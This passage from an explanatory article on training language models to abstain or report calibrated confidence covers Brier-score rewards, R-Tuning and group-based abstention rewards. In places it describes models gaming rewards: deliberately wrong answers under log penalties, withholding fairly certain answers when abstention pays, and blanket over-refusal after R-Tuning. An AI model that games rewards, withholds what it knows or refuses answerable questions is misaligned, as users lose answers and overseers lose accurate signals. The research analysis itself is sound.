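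where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

For the birthday, the model earns almost exactly 0 if it states 0.3% confidence in its date, but loses about 0.8 if it states 90% confidence in the same date. The model still names a date but no longer presents it as a fact.

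A penalty based on the logarithm of the stated probability, another common measure for forecasts, would lead training to favor deliberate errors on hard questions. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer that the model knew to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score doesn't have this problem.

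Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on HotpotQA questions that came with several paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of confidence, between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
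| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This approach largely avoids the rarity problem. Every prompt includes a request for a confidence level, so the model only has to learn which number to write rather than discover an unusual response. Users can also choose their own cutoff, perhaps 90% for a drug dose and 40% for a pub quiz.

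But the model's stated confidence is less useful on new material. A calibration error of 0.21 means that stated confidence was off by about 21 points on average, enough to make a fixed cutoff misleading. Even on HotpotQA, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time. A model can be almost perfectly calibrated and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

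### Does a model need examples of abstention first?

*KARL* directly tests whether reinforcement learning can bring back a response that has disappeared. One variant used the right-or-wrong reward throughout the first stage, and the model stopped abstaining. The second stage offered a reward for abstaining whenever the whole group of answers was wrong, but the model never abstained, so it never received that reward. It finished with 55.5% right answers, 44.5% wrong answers and no abstentions.

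Wu and colleagues found a similar limit for right answers. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, sampling up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most others. They counted a right answer as within a model's support if at least one sampled answer was correct.

| Trained model | Answered by both | Gained | Lost | Answered by neither |
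| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

A question counts as "gained" if only the trained model ever got it right, and as "lost" if only the original did. For every trained model, gained questions were at most 2% of the questions it got right. On 433 short factual questions, the first version of ProRL gained 3 and lost 26. Training did improve reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its base model, but both models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each.

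These counts are of correct answers, and Wu and colleagues did not measure abstention. Their definition of support also includes behavior too rare for training to reinforce. A model that abstains once in a thousand answers, for example, has an 87% chance of abstaining at least once in 2,048 samples, so abstention would usually count as supported.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to sample the answer first. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, once with fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34.

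Before their reinforcement learning runs, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to abstain on half the exam questions and 40% of the trivia questions, apparently regardless of whether it knew the answers. Reinforcement learning then moved the abstentions to unfamiliar questions. Their results therefore show that a reward can teach a model when to abstain, but not that it can make a model start abstaining.

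Examples are not always necessary, and a prompt that already leads the model to abstain on a few percent of questions may be enough. The Llama model in *KARL* abstained on 6% of questions before any extra training, because the prompt allowed it to, and training with the fixed reward raised this to 53.6%. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned models learned to refuse unanswerable problems within about 50 training steps, while the larger of the two base models took 100 to 150.

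Training on examples can change a model's behavior quickly. Becker and colleagues' rewriting method, for instance, raised refusals from 4 to 252 of 500 biographies. But training on examples alone is risky because the model may apply them far too widely. R-Tuning relabels questions the model can't answer with "I don't know" and fine-tunes on the result. *KARL* and Wei and colleagues both tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on material unlike the training questions.

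| Test | Right before training | Right after R-Tuning | Abstained after R-Tuning | Right after abstention rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice science (*KARL*) | 81.7% | 10.3% | 87.8% | 80.0% |
| School mathematics (Wei and colleagues) | 83.0% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 84.6% |

After R-Tuning, the model refused most of the questions that it had answered correctly before. With each paper's own reinforcement learning method, shown in the last column, the models kept almost all of their right answers. It therefore seems best to train first on a small number of examples, so that the model can abstain, and then use a reward to teach it when to abstain. Even a small number of examples can do harm. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics. This gave their best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects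 dropped significantly.

### Honesty and accuracy

All these rewards compare the model's answer with a reference answer, so they measure accuracy, which is agreement with the facts. Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it has learned, and an answer can have either one without the other. The table assumes that the model states its answers without hedging.

| What the model has learned | Response | Honest | Accurate | Reward |
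| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | States it | yes | yes | 1 |
| A wrong answer | States it | yes | no | −1 |
| Nothing useful | Guesses correctly | no | yes | 1 |
| Nothing useful | "I don't know" | yes | makes no claim | 0 |
| The right answer | "I don't know" | no | makes no claim | 0 |

A lucky guess earns the same reward as a known answer, and a justified abstention earns the same as a withheld answer. The reward also penalizes honest mistakes. The base model wrongly gave dark matter's share of all matter as 27% in all ten of its answers, as consistently as it would state a fact. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's knowledge may include false beliefs like this one. Penalizing wrong answers would push the model toward "I don't know", which would spare users a false claim, but the model would be denying that it has an answer when it plainly does.

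When the reward for abstaining is high, a model can gain more reward by withholding an answer it is fairly sure of. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, a model that is 70% sure of an answer gets a higher expected reward by saying "I don't know". A reader would reasonably conclude that the model had no idea. "I think it's Leeds, but I'm not certain" would be more honest. A model that states its confidence can respond this way, but the three-valued reward has no category for such a response.

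Whether a model is withholding an answer also depends on how we define knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that a probe could detect inside a model but that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. For these facts, "I don't know" fairly describes what the model can produce, but not everything it has stored.

The group-based reward in *KARL* comes closest to penalizing withheld answers, because an abstention loses a point if another sample from the same model gets the question right. But the reward still depends on the reference answer. If every sample gives the same wrong figure for dark matter, 27%, the reward treats the question as one the model can't answer, and abstaining earns a point. A reward for honesty would instead compare each response with the model's usual answer, true or not, so it would reward the model for repeating the mistake.
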